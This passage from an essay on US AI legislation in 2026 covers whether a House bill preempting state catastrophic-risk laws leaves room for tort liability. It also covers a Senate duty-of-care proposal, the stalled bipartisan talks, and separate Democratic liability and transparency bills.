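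The bill seems to leave room for this. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would preserve laws that apply generally, which should include ordinary negligence. States could probably also make developers strictly liable, because the bill does not list liability among the forbidden subjects. Developers would no doubt test these limits in court. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred many lawsuits by injured patients. An explicit sentence preserving tort claims would be safer. In September, the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

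Senate negotiators discussed going further. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reports that their proposal would give developers a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

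This would join the two instruments more closely than the House bill does. An official could ask the developer why it did not take the $200 million precaution, and the developer would have to give a reason. But the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design a biological or nuclear weapon. If those laws included tort law, and only the government could enforce the new duty of care, the victims of such an attack would have no claim, much as under SB 3444. Nobody outside the talks could check whether these two conditions held, because the negotiators had published no text by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

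Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not reached agreement. Any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

Some Democrats have kept liability and transparency rules in separate bills. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two proposals released on the same day: a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a plan by Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, to address catastrophic risks. Separate bills avoid trading one kind of rule for the other, but they also leave out the bargain over state law that has attracted Republican support.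 Any federal bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
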